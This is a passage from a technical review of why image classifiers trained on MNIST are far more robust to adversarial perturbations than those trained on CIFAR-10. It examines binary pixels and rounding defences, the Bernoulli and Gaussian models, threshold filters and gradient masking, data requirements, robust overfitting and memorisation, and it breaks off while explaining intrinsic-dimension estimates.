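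So the theorem cannot explain why these networks became easier to fool at higher resolution. Localisation also does not prove that robust classifiers exist for these datasets, because the researchers could not measure how well separated the classes were, which they describe as generally intractable to do for real images. They left open whether the effect comes from high-dimensional geometry, the distribution of images or the design of neural networks.

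Networks that classify the same photographs can also differ widely in robustness. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) estimates the dimension of the set of inputs each network assigns to a class, using ImageNet networks from RobustBench. Networks with higher ℓ∞ robust accuracy had lower-dimensional sets, and those sets lay farther from images of random noise. This is a correlation, and robust training may itself shrink the sets.

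## MNIST's almost black-and-white pixels as the cause

The resizing experiments suggest that pixel values matter more than the number of pixels. A second explanation for the gap is that MNIST is the unusual dataset of the two. Its pixels are almost all black or white, so a classifier can undo most of an attack by rounding each pixel to 0 or 1.

A histogram of MNIST pixel values in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) has two peaks, near 0 and near 1. CIFAR-10 values roughly follow a normal distribution, according to *On the transferability of adversarial examples between convex and 01 loss models* (2020), which puts many of them in the middle of the range.

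With the MNIST budget of 0.3, an attacker can raise a black pixel from 0 to at most 0.3, or lower a white one from 1 to no less than 0.7. The black pixel stays below 0.5 and the white one above it, so rounding restores their original values.

A CIFAR-10 value of 0.49 has no such protection. The attacker can add 8/255 (about 0.031) to bring it to 0.521, which rounds to 1 instead of 0, so rounding enlarges the change to 1. If a photograph's 3,072 values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 6% of them, or 193, would be close enough to 0.5 for the attacker to flip. Flipping them all would change the rounded image by an ℓ2 distance of 13.9, eight times the maximum of 1.74 without rounding.

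The edges of pen strokes in MNIST are grey. An attacker can push a grey pixel from 0.4 to 0.7, which changes the value it rounds to, so rounding should stop most attacks but not all.

### Rounding as a defence

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, added a rounding step before the networks that the MIT group had released. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so PGD could not use the exact gradient to update the image. Their attack therefore ran the network on the rounded image but computed gradients through a smooth approximation of the rounding.

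They also tested Fashion-MNIST, which has the same image size, number of images and number of classes as MNIST, but its clothing images contain more grey. Each cell in the table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy. "Retrained" means that the network was trained further on rounded images.

| Network and budget | No rounding | Rounded to 0 or 1 | Rounded and retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training, 0.3 | 99.2% / 0.0% | 98.8% / 75.4% | 99.1% / 80.9% |
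| MNIST, adversarial training, 0.3 | 98.4% / 92.7% | 98.2% / 97.3% | 98.5% / 92.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary training, 0.1 | 91.2% / 0.0% | 77.2% / 38.1% | 86.4% / 41.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial training, 0.1 | 86.3% / 71.5% | 82.7% / 66.5% | 86.2% / 70.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training, 2/255 | 95.0% / 4.2% | 38.3% / 18.1% | 80.4% / 46.4% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training, 8/255 | 87.3% / 45.5% | 74.6% / 34.3% | 78.4% / 38.3% |

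On MNIST, rounding each pixel to black or white raised an undefended network's robust accuracy from 0% to about 75%, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. The exact figures depend on the attack, since an attack that uses an approximate gradient can miss adversarial examples. Schott and colleagues tested their own network with rounded inputs against a wider range of attacks and found 64% robust accuracy at the same perturbation budget.

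Rounding helped an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network at a quarter of the standard budget, but clean accuracy fell by almost 15 points even after retraining. At the standard budget, rounding made the adversarially trained network worse. Results for Fashion-MNIST were between those for MNIST and CIFAR-10. Input dimension cannot explain the difference between Fashion-MNIST and MNIST, because both have 784 pixels per image, but the two datasets differ in their classes as well as their pixel values.

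Finer rounding preserves more of a photograph but gives less protection. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 could push about 44% of evenly spread values to a different level if there are 8 levels, and all of them if there are 32. Chen and colleagues got their best result on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, 47.2%, with 32 levels. They also built palettes from the dataset's most common colours, but one with 300 colours reached only 46.9%.

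Chen and colleagues explain this as a conflict between two requirements. The levels must be far enough apart that an attack cannot move a pixel from one to another, and each pixel must be close enough to some level that rounding does not destroy the picture. MNIST pixels form two well-separated clusters, so two levels meet both requirements, but CIFAR-10 colours form no such clusters.

### The Bernoulli model

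Rounding may also reduce the number of training images a robust classifier needs. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* for their Bernoulli model, an artificial dataset modelled on MNIST.

Each image has d pixels, and each pixel is either −1 (black) or +1 (white). There are two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A fixed pattern θ\*, also made of −1s and +1s, represents the first class, and its negative represents the second. To draw an image x, choose a class at random and then set each pixel independently:

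x_i = y · θ\*_i with probability 1/2 + τ

x_i = −y · θ\*_i with probability 1/2 − τ

τ controls how closely images follow their class's pattern. At τ = 1/2 every image is an exact copy of the pattern, and at τ = 0 the pixels are pure noise. Schmidt and colleagues studied values of τ around a constant times d^(−1/4), where d is the number of pixels. For a 784-pixel image and a constant of 1, τ is about 0.189, so each pixel matches its class's pattern with a probability of about 69%.

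**One image is enough for clean accuracy.** Take a single training image x with label y and use w = y · x as the weights of a linear classifier, which assigns a new image x′ to a class by the sign of w · x′. Suppose the new image belongs to the first class. A pixel adds +1 to the score if the training image and the new one both match their class's pattern there, or both depart from it, and −1 otherwise. The probability of +1 is

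(1/2 + τ)² + (1/2 − τ)² = 1/2 + 2τ²

The average contribution per pixel is therefore 4τ², or 0.143 in this example. Over 784 pixels this adds up to an average score of 112, with a standard deviation of only about 28. The score is typically four standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so the classifier gets far fewer than 1% of images wrong. In general, the average score grows as τ²d and its standard deviation as √d, so τ must be at least of order d^(−1/4) for one image to suffice.

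**A linear classifier needs many more images to be robust.** As in the linear argument about input dimension, an attacker can lower the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Here every weight is −1 or +1, so the sum is 784, and an ε of 0.143 is enough to reduce the average score of 112 to zero. About 31% of the weights have the wrong sign because the training image differed from the pattern at those pixels. These weights reduce the score on clean images, and an attacker can use each of them to lower the score as much as each correct weight.

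Averaging many training images brings the weights closer to θ\*. With w equal to θ\*, the average score would be 2τd, or 296, and the attacker would need a budget of 2τ, or 0.378, to cancel it. No linear classifier can do better than that on average. Schmidt and colleagues proved that, for budgets below 3τ, every method of learning a linear classifier has an expected error under attack close to 1/2, no better than guessing, unless the number of training images is at least of the order of

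ε²d / log d

At budgets comparable to τ, ε² is about 1/√d, so the requirement grows roughly as √d, compared with a single image for clean accuracy.

**A threshold removes the extra requirement.** Let T replace every non-negative pixel value with +1 and every negative one with −1. An attacker with a budget ε below 1 cannot change the sign of a pixel at −1 or +1, so T restores the original image. If the one-image classifier receives T(x) instead of x, its error under attack equals its clean error, which is at most 1% for a suitable τ.

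Pixel values here run from −1 to +1 instead of the usual 0 to 1, so these budgets are twice as large. The limit of 1 corresponds to 0.5 on the usual scale, the budget at which an attacker can turn any image grey. MNIST's 0.3 becomes 0.6, which no linear classifier in the example can withstand but a classifier with a threshold easily can.

Schmidt and colleagues contrasted this with a model whose pixel values follow a normal distribution, in which every classifier needs more data to be robust. The two kinds of data are equally easy to classify without an attacker, so clean accuracy is a poor guide to how hard robust classification will be. The theorems show how black-and-white pixels could reduce the data needed for robustness, but real digits are not noisy copies of one pattern and neural networks are not linear, so experiments are needed to test whether networks benefit in practice.

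### Threshold filters in trained networks

Adversarial training leads MNIST networks to build thresholds without anyone programming them. Mądry and colleagues compared an ordinarily trained MNIST network with two adversarially trained ones that differed only in their random starting weights. In the first layer of both robust networks, only 3 of the 32 filters did anything, and each of these had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter does not combine neighbouring pixels at all. It multiplies one pixel by a constant, subtracts another constant and outputs zero if the result is negative:

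ReLU(αx − β)

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, gave approximate values for the three filters in one of these networks. Two of them switch on when a pixel exceeds 0.3 (ε), and their outputs then rise with slopes of 0.6 and 1.34. The third switches on above 0.7 (1 − ε) and has a slope of 0.86.

If an attacker raises a black pixel from 0 to 0.3, all three filters still output zero, so the change disappears in the first layer. If the attacker lowers a white pixel from 1 to 0.7, the outputs fall from 0.42, 0.94 and 0.26 to 0.24, 0.54 and 0, which still distinguishes the pixel from a black one. Since most MNIST pixels are black, the filters remove most of what the attacker can do.

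These thresholds would also explain why the network's accuracy falls sharply just beyond a budget of 0.3, where every black pixel can begin to activate the filters. A threshold halfway between black and white tolerates larger changes to each pixel. *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* (2019) describes an MNIST classifier that rounds its input and was adversarially trained at a budget of 0.3. At a budget of 0.35, it kept 87.13% accuracy, more than twice that of the released MIT network.

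Later layers changed too. The second layer's weights were sparser than the ordinary network's and covered a wider range. In the output layer, both robust networks learned similar, very uneven biases for and against particular digits, perhaps because some digits are easier to attack and the network learned to predict them less readily.

Mądry and colleagues tried building these features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, but PGD fooled the network on every test image. Simple rounding did better, with 64% to 81% robust accuracy. One likely reason is that rounding removes small changes to both black and white pixels, whereas a filter such as ReLU(x − 0.3) passes on changes to any pixel above its threshold, and later layers have to learn to tolerate them.

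Schmidt and colleagues had more success with fixed thresholds. They replaced the first layer of an MNIST network with two channels that could not change during training, ReLU(x − ε) and ReLU(x − (1 − ε)), and trained the rest on MNIST subsets of different sizes. These networks needed significantly fewer images to reach a given robust accuracy. At a test budget of 0.1, they came close to the best robust accuracy then known even with ordinary training.

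The original network could have learned the same filters, so the fixed layer made it less flexible. But the layer supplied prior knowledge about the pixels, which the network would otherwise have had to learn from attacked images. On CIFAR-10, threshold filters made no significant difference, which fits the Bernoulli model because the pixels there are not nearly binary. These tests used PGD with 20 steps, which is a weak attack for MNIST, so the absolute accuracies are probably somewhat too high.

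*Can Attention Masks Improve Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) suggests instead that rounding works on MNIST because it returns most of the background to exactly 0, which separates the digit from its surroundings and leaves the attacker less of the image to exploit. If so, hiding the background should also help on datasets whose pixels are not black and white. The paper reports that masks covering the background did improve robustness, including when combined with adversarial training.

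This fits the learned filters, which remove the perturbation completely from the black background but only partly from the white strokes. The two readings lead to the same conclusion about MNIST, where the background and the black pixels are nearly the same. In a photograph, some other step must first find the object, and an attacker may be able to mislead that step too.

### Weakness under other norms

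A threshold protects against small changes to every pixel but not against large changes to a few. With an ℓ2 budget of 1.5, an attacker can raise nine black pixels from 0 to 0.5, since √(9 × 0.5²) = 1.5, and rounding then turns all nine white. Critics therefore regard the MNIST result as a narrow success.

Schott and colleagues tested six MNIST classifiers against three kinds of attack. One classifier, nearest neighbour, gives each image the label of the most similar training image. Two others use the team's own method, analysis by synthesis (ABS), which learns a separate model of how each digit looks and chooses the digit whose model best reproduces the image. The table gives accuracy under the strongest combination of attacks and, in brackets, the median size of the smallest change that caused an error.

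| Classifier | Clean | ℓ∞, 0.3 | ℓ2, 1.5 | Any 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 0% (0.08) | 8% (1.1) | 19% (9 pixels) |
| Ordinary network, rounded inputs | 98.5% | 64% (0.34) | 3% (0.9) | 38% (11 pixels) |
| Nearest neighbour | 96.9% | 22% (0.19) | 53% (1.5) | 34% (10 pixels) |
| Mądry and colleagues' network | 98.8% | 88% (0.34) | 35% (1.4) | 0% (4 pixels) |
| ABS | 99.0% | 8% (0.23) | 80% (2.3) | 78% (22 pixels) |
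| ABS, rounded inputs | 99.0% | 77% (0.44) | 39% (1.3) | 82% (36 pixels) |

The adversarially trained network was only a little harder to fool than the ordinary one when the attack's changes were measured in the ℓ2 norm. It was easier to fool than the ordinary one when the attacker could change a few pixels by any amount, and changing four was typically enough.

The two ABS rows perhaps show the effect of rounding most clearly, because the classifiers share the same weights and differ only in rounding at test time and a small adjustment to the score for each digit. Rounding raised accuracy under ℓ∞ attack from 8% to 77% and halved it under ℓ2 attack. Much of the high ℓ∞ robustness on MNIST therefore seems to come from combining almost black-and-white pixels with a norm that limits the change to each pixel separately.

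The thresholds also explain why gradient attacks had greatly overstated the MIT network's ℓ2 robustness. Mądry and colleagues' ℓ2 results implied a median distance of more than 5 to the nearest adversarial example. Schott and colleagues lowered the estimate to 1.4 with the Boundary Attack, which uses only the classes the network predicts.

Tramèr and Boneh traced the error to the first layer. A black pixel lies on the flat part of every threshold filter, where the slope is zero. An ℓ2 attacker could benefit from pushing a few pixels past 0.3, but the large filters have no gradient at the starting point to show which ones. The loss resembles a step function, and PGD stays on the flat part, a problem known as gradient masking.

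In their own copy of the MNIST network, trained at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 2 left 78.1% accuracy. The Boundary Attack left 14.0%, and all the ℓ2 attacks combined left 11.3%, compared with 8.5% for an ordinary network. This masking casts little doubt on the ℓ∞ result. An attack limited to 0.3 keeps most pixels between 0 and 0.3 or between 0.7 and 1, where no large filter switches on or off, so the loss is flat but smooth enough for PGD to climb. A decision-based ℓ∞ attack was weaker than PGD on this network, leaving 98.5% accuracy compared with 91.1%.

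*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) describes similar threshold filters in another ℓ∞-robust MNIST network but reports no consistent relation between their number and gradient masking, so counting them is not a reliable way to detect it.

Tramèr and Boneh trained MNIST networks on ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, using the most damaging of the three for each image. The networks still learned thresholds and masked their gradients, and accuracy was 52.4% when the attacker could choose any of the three norms. A network trained only against ℓ2 attacks had 71.8% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks but 0.4% under ℓ∞ attacks of size 0.3.

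Networks trained on CIFAR-10 can also be robust in one norm but not in another. Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 network, trained at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, had 71.0% accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack of that size but only 16.4% under an ℓ1 attack. MNIST differed in that gradient attacks failed to reveal the weakness, whereas on CIFAR-10 they were the most effective ℓ1 attacks.

Rounding can also make a classifier ignore changes that alter the digit. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* includes a simple MNIST classifier that rounds its inputs, which makes it robust to ℓ∞ changes of up to about 0.5. Within a budget this large, an attacker can draw grey strokes that make a person read a different digit but that disappear when rounded. The classifier then confidently gives the old label, which is now wrong.

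### The part of the gap that thresholds leave open

Thresholds explain well why MNIST networks can resist perturbations as large as 0.3, but they do not explain why CIFAR-10 networks do so badly against perturbations of at most 0.031.

An undefended MNIST network is much more robust at the smaller budget of 8/255 than an undefended CIFAR-10 network. Schott and colleagues tested an ordinary MNIST network, with neither a rounding step nor adversarial training to teach it thresholds, and found that the median ℓ∞ change needed to fool it was 0.08. It would therefore still classify more than half of the test images correctly at 8/255. At the same budget, PGD reduced the accuracy of the MIT group's ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network to 3.5%.

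The gap between MNIST and CIFAR-10 also appears in the ℓ2 norm, where thresholds give little protection. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, searched for the shortest ℓ2 change that would fool networks on each dataset. Changes of length 0.5 fooled an ordinary CIFAR-10 network on every test image. At length 2, an ordinary MNIST network still classified 1.8% of images correctly, close to the 2.7% for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. The adversarially trained MNIST network classified 69.0% correctly, though a gradient-based search may have overstated that figure.

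Black-and-white pixels may contribute to the gap in a second way. A pixel at 0 or 1 can move in only one direction, so the pixel range rules out many of the changes an attacker might want to make. Paiton and colleagues also searched for further adversarial changes at right angles to the ones already found. They reached their cap of 50 on every CIFAR-10 image but found fewer than 30 on more than 95% of MNIST images, and they attributed the difficulty to MNIST's pixels being close to the ends of the range.

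Later networks exceed 65% robust accuracy on the same CIFAR-10 photographs, so the pixel values alone cannot explain the 45.8% figure, even with both effects combined. CIFAR-10 lacks MNIST's shortcut, but this does not show how much of its low score comes from too few training images, harder classes or a demanding perturbation budget. Separating these causes from the pixel values requires grey versions of MNIST digits or near-binary versions of CIFAR-10 photographs, and researchers have made both.

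## Too few training images as the cause

A third explanation is that CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, though enough for ordinary classification, are too few for a network to learn which features survive an attack. The network has to learn this from the images because CIFAR-10 lacks MNIST's shortcut.

The idea that CIFAR-10 has too few training images came from comparing accuracy on training images with accuracy on test images. Schmidt and colleagues trained a network on each dataset with PGD and tracked its accuracy under attack. On MNIST, accuracy on attacked test images reached about 90% and stayed close to accuracy on attacked training images. On CIFAR-10, the network correctly classified nearly all the attacked training images but only 47% of the attacked test images. Its accuracy on clean test images was about 87%.

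The robust generalisation gap is robust accuracy on training images minus robust accuracy on test images. On CIFAR-10 it was about 50 points, more than the 43.5-point difference between the original MNIST and CIFAR-10 results. A CIFAR-10 network that did as well on test images as on training images would have had higher robust accuracy than the MNIST network.

So the network was large enough to fit the attacked training images, and PGD training did fit them. More data is the usual remedy when a network fails only on new images. But a network can fit its training images by memorising them, so high training accuracy does not prove that this one was close to learning a robust rule.

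### The Gaussian model

The other artificial dataset that Schmidt and colleagues studied, the Gaussian model, has normally distributed pixel values instead of black-and-white ones. There are again two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and an unknown pattern θ\* made of d numbers. The pattern has length √d, so its entries have a typical size of 1. Each image is the pattern or its negative, plus noise:

x = y · θ\* + σ · g

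Here g is a list of d independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and σ sets the strength of the noise. Schmidt and colleagues studied values of σ up to a constant times d^(1/4).

As in the Bernoulli model, one training image is enough for clean accuracy. Suppose that d is 3,072, the entries of θ\* are all +1 or −1, and σ is 3.72, which is half of d^(1/4). With this much noise, a single pixel value has the correct sign only 61% of the time. The same one-image classifier, w = y · x, still gives new images from the first class an average score of 3,072, with a standard deviation of about 820, so it misclassifies far fewer than 1% of images.

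The classifier is much weaker under attack. Its weights are mostly noise and have an average size of 3.08, so by the same calculation as before, an ε of about 0.33 cancels the average score. Averaging n training images, each multiplied by its label, divides the noise in the weights by √n. With 14 images, the average size of a weight falls to about 1.16, and the attacker needs an ε of about 0.86. Without any noise in the weights, the attacker would need an ε of 1.

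In general, this averaging method has an error under attack of at most 1% if the number of training images is at least of the order of

ε²√d

for budgets between ¼ · d^(−1/4) and ¼. Below that range, one image is enough. Schmidt and colleagues also proved that every learning algorithm, linear or not, does little better than guessing if it has fewer than about ε²√d / log d images. For a fixed budget, robustness therefore needs about √d times as much data as clean accuracy, give or take the logarithm.

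*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019) removes the logarithmic gap between the two results by giving the exact lowest error for any number of training images. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) studies the same model and reports that the extra images do not need labels. Unlabelled images can reveal the line along which the two classes differ, and a labelled image can then show which end belongs to which class.

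### Why no learning algorithm can avoid the requirement

The proof starts by treating the pattern as random, with each entry drawn from a standard normal distribution. The best estimate of the pattern from n training images is the average of the images after each is multiplied by its label, shrunk towards zero to allow for noise. Given only the training data, new images from the first class follow a normal distribution centred on this estimate, z, and new images from the second class follow a normal distribution with the same spread centred on −z.

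Suppose no entry of z is larger than ε in absolute value. The attacker can then subtract z from every image in the first class and add it to every image in the second. Both classes now have the same distribution, centred on zero, so any classifier has an expected error of at least 1/2.

With few training images, z is small enough for this attack. Its entries have a typical size of √(n/(σ² + n)), which is about √n/σ when n is much smaller than σ². The largest of d such entries is bigger by a factor of about √(2 log d). The attack therefore stays within the budget if

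(√n/σ) · √(2 log d) ≤ ε, or n ≤ ε²σ² / (2 log d)

The full proof has 8 in place of 2. When σ² is of the order of √d, this gives the stated bound.

This attacker knows the training images but not the classifier, and makes the same change to every image in a class. A threshold would undo that change on black-and-white images.

### The formula applied to MNIST and CIFAR-10

ε²√d is about 2.5 for MNIST (0.3² × 28) and about 0.055 for CIFAR-10 ((8/255)² × 55.4). Taken literally, the formula implies that MNIST needs 46 times as many images as CIFAR-10, whereas this explanation requires CIFAR-10 to need more.

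Neither dataset fits the theorems well. MNIST's budget of 0.3 is above ¼, the largest budget for which the averaging method has a guarantee. CIFAR-10's budget of 0.031 is just below ¼ · d^(−1/4), or 0.034, and below that threshold the model requires only one training image. With σ set to d^(1/4), the proved minimum number of training images is less than one for both datasets.

The main problem is that the averages of the two classes in the Gaussian model differ by about 2 at each pixel, which is impossible for pixel values between 0 and 1. The noise in the model also comes from a formula, whereas the noise in real images has to be measured.

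The formula can be adapted to other scales. Let m be half the typical difference between two class averages at a pixel, and let s be the typical noise there. Dividing everything by m converts the pixel values to the model's units, with a budget of ε/m and noise of s/m. Leaving out the logarithm, the number of images needed is then proportional to

(ε/m)² · (s/m)² = ε²s² / m⁴

MNIST's larger perturbation budget alone would make it need 91 times as many training images as CIFAR-10. But the number needed also depends on the fourth power of m, so a modest difference in m could outweigh this. If the noise were equal and the class averages were a fifth as far apart on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-10 would need about seven times as many images as MNIST. Photographs are not fixed patterns with independent noise at each pixel, so this calculation shows only how sensitive the prediction is to the data.

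Schmidt and colleagues acknowledged that real images might have much less noise than the images in their model. They also pointed out that a learning algorithm could do well on the patterns that occur in practice while failing on most others, especially if its design includes some prior knowledge of images, as the design of a convolutional network does. Their theorems show that a shortage of data can produce good clean accuracy with poor robust accuracy, but not that it does so on CIFAR-10.

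In theory about newer networks, the number of training images needed also depends on the data. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) studies networks that divide an image into patches and learn which patches to attend to. It bounds their error under attack if the attack budget is small compared with the signal and the number of training images, multiplied by the squared signal-to-noise ratio, is large enough. Halving the signal-to-noise ratio would quadruple the number of images needed.

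### Training sets of different sizes

Schmidt and colleagues also measured how accuracy changes with the number of training images. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which has more than 600,000 colour photographs of house numbers for training.

They trained networks with PGD on random subsets of each dataset, keeping the classes balanced and building each larger subset by adding images to the previous one. They then attacked the networks with 20-step PGD at several budgets. For each subset and test budget, they reported the best accuracy over all training budgets and network sizes they tried, so that the curves would depend more on the data than on any one network.

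On all three datasets, networks needed significantly more training images to reach a given accuracy under attack than to reach it on unaltered images. SVHN was the only dataset large enough for both accuracies to level off, and accuracy on unaltered images did so with considerably fewer training images.

These curves are better evidence for the explanation than the formula is, because they come from real images and neural networks. They also show that robustness requires extra images on MNIST too, but that 60,000 are enough. For CIFAR-10, the curves suggest that more images would raise robust accuracy but cannot show by how much.

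### Robust overfitting

A shortage of data should also make a network get worse on new images as training continues, even while it keeps improving on its training images. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) found this pattern and called it robust overfitting. It is unusual in deep learning, where longer ordinary training seldom harms test accuracy.

In "Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning", Rice and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and measured robust accuracy against a 10-step PGD attack throughout training. They cut the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update, after 100 and 150 passes through the data. Robust accuracy on test images peaked at 56.8% soon after the first cut, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling.

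Other datasets showed the same decline under ℓ∞ attacks:

| Dataset | Budget | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 points |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 points |

Rice and colleagues did not test MNIST. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy fell less under ℓ2 attacks, by 2.7 points. Neither smoother learning-rate schedules nor a different network width prevented the fall, although wider networks were more robust overall.

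The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means using the version of the network from the point in training when it was most robust. To find that point without looking at the test images, Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images and monitored robust accuracy on them. With a smaller network, the version chosen this way had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test images, compared with 53.3% for the version that did best on those images.

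With early stopping, ordinary PGD training matched TRADES, a newer method that had seemed clearly better. Rice and colleagues also tried penalising large weights, masking part of each image and blending pairs of images, but none of these did better than early stopping alone. Only adding extra unlabelled photographs to early stopping clearly improved the results, as one would expect if there were too few training images.

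Robust overfitting accounts for only part of the difference between the datasets. Early stopping recovered about 8 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the result was still more than 32 points below the 89.3% on MNIST.

### What networks memorise

Li and Li (2023), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, proposed that networks go wrong during training by memorising a small region around each training image. The theorems about data requirements do not cover what happens inside a network during training.

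They described a classifier that does this explicitly. It starts with an ordinary network that is accurate but easy to fool. Around each training image, it adds a ball with a radius equal to the attacker's budget and assigns that image's label to everything inside. The classifier then resists every attack on the training images and is still accurate on unaltered test images. But a new image lies outside the balls, so an attacker can fool the classifier as easily as before the balls were added. This gap in robustness between training images and new images is an extreme version of the CIFAR-10 result.

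Memorising also takes relatively few parameters. For N training images with D values each, the balls add roughly N × D parameters to the network, ignoring logarithmic factors. Li and Li proved that for some data, a network that is also robust on new images needs exponentially many parameters in D, even when the classes are far enough apart for a robust classifier to exist. They also proved that adversarial training leads a two-layer network to memorise in this way on simplified data. If the same happens on CIFAR-10, the network's near-perfect accuracy on attacked training images is a poor measure of how close it came to learning a robust rule.

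Later experiments suggest that networks memorise some images much more than others. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often a network misclassified them during training. They then trained networks either without the 10,000 easiest or hardest images, or on those images alone. The table gives the results of adversarial training.

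| Training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| Without the 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| Without the 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |
| Only the 10,000 easiest | 61.63% | 39.56% |
| Only the 10,000 hardest | 19.92% | 8.68% |

Removing the hardest fifth of the training images made the network slightly more robust, so more data does not always help. In ordinary training, the hard images were nearly as useful as the easy ones, with 10,000 hard images giving 77.60% clean accuracy and 10,000 easy ones giving 78.46%. But adversarial training on the hard images alone gave robust accuracy below the 10% expected from guessing.

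In another test, networks reached up to 100% robust accuracy on the 5,000 hardest images when trained on them and 0% otherwise. Robust accuracy on the easy images stayed high even without training on them. Lee and colleagues concluded that adversarial training fits the hard images only by memorising them. Removing more than about 20% of the images lowered robust accuracy again, and removal helped less at smaller budgets.

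Which images are too hard depends partly on the network. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) trained 60 networks of each design, using six training methods with ten random starts each, and examined each network at its most robust point in training. The number of CIFAR-10 training images that all 60 got wrong was 8,979 for MobileNet-V2, a small network, 5,217 for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for the much larger WRN-34-10.

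Wrong labels cannot be the main reason for the failures, since larger networks could learn many of these images. Lee and Chung argue that a small network cannot represent the robust features that identify such images. As training continues to reduce its loss on them, the network memorises their random details, which eventually weakens what it has learned from other images. They proved this for a simplified two-layer network. If they are right, a larger network could reduce robust overfitting without new photographs, although Rice and colleagues still found a marked decline in their widest networks.

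*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) examines the features that networks lose late in training, such as wheels, which cars and lorries share. A wheel helps a network tell a car from a cat, but it also raises the score for "lorry". Early in training, the network benefits from using wheels. Once its loss is low, it can reduce the loss further by relying on features that only cars have, and it loses some robustness on new images.

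To test this, Wei and colleagues measured the similarity between the features a ResNet-18 used for different CIFAR-10 classes. The similarity rose until robust accuracy peaked, after 108 of 200 passes through the data, and then both fell. This timing does not prove that losing shared features caused the decline, but a theorem about artificial data supports the idea. They also found that robust overfitting was much milder at a budget of 2/255 than at 8/255, which agrees with the Gaussian model's prediction that larger budgets need more data.

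Two theoretical papers link overfitting more directly to the finite size of the training sample. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) studies a method related to adversarial training and attributes its overfitting mainly to statistical error, the difference between the training sample and the full distribution, which the method ignores. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) considers data whose labels are partly random. It proves that if a sufficiently smooth function fits the training labels more closely than this randomness should allow, its loss under attack must be higher on new data than on the training data.

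### Why 60,000 digits can be enough when 50,000 photographs are not

MNIST has only 10,000 more training images than CIFAR-10, which cannot explain a gap of more than 43 points. In the Gaussian model, the largest perturbation a classifier can withstand grows with the square root of the number of training images. Adding 10,000 images to CIFAR-10, an increase of 20%, would therefore raise this limit by only about 10%, from 8/255 to about 8.8/255.

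The explanation depends instead on how many images each dataset needs. ImageNet has more than a million training photographs, yet its networks overfitted far more than those trained on CIFAR-10, even at half the perturbation budget. A shortage of data can therefore explain why the CIFAR-10 network fails on new photographs, but some property of the images must explain why CIFAR-10 needs so many more than MNIST.

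SVHN has the same ten digits as MNIST and the same number of pixel values per image as CIFAR-10. At a budget of 8/255, its best robust accuracy was 61.0%, only 4.2 points above CIFAR-10's, so having digits as classes evidently doesn't make a dataset easy by itself. The digits in SVHN appear in many colours, typefaces and settings, whereas those in MNIST are white strokes on a black background.

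## More complex and more easily confused classes as the cause

CIFAR-10's photographs may also be harder to classify robustly than MNIST's digits, however many training images a network has. Photographs of cats differ in pose, background, colour and lighting, and many look much like photographs of dogs, whereas handwritten 3s differ mainly in slant, proportions and line thickness. A robust boundary has to separate the classes and leave room on both sides for the attacker's changes, which is harder when the classes are varied and overlap in appearance. This would also explain why SVHN's digits are almost as hard to defend as CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles.

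### Estimating intrinsic dimension

Intrinsic dimension is one measure of a dataset's variety. If digits differed only in slant and thickness, their images would form a two-dimensional surface inside the 784-dimensional space of pixel values, so the intrinsic dimension would be 2.

Most estimates use the distances between neighbouring images. If images lie evenly around a given image in d dimensions, the number within a distance r grows as r^d. Doubling r takes in four times as many neighbours in two dimensions and about a million times as many in twenty. In high dimensions, an image's nearest neighbours are therefore all at nearly the same distance. If T_j is the distance to the jth nearest neighbour, the usual estimate from k neighbours is

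d ≈ 1 / [average of log(T_k / T_j) over j = 1, …, k − 1]

Suppose an image's three nearest neighbours are at distances of 8, 9 and 10. The natural logarithms of 10/8 and 10/9 are 0.22 and 0.11. Their average is 0.16, and the reciprocal of that average gives an estimated intrinsic dimension of about 6. Distances of 9.2, 9.6 and 10 give an estimate of about 16. For a whole dataset, researchers average the logarithms over all images before taking the reciprocal.

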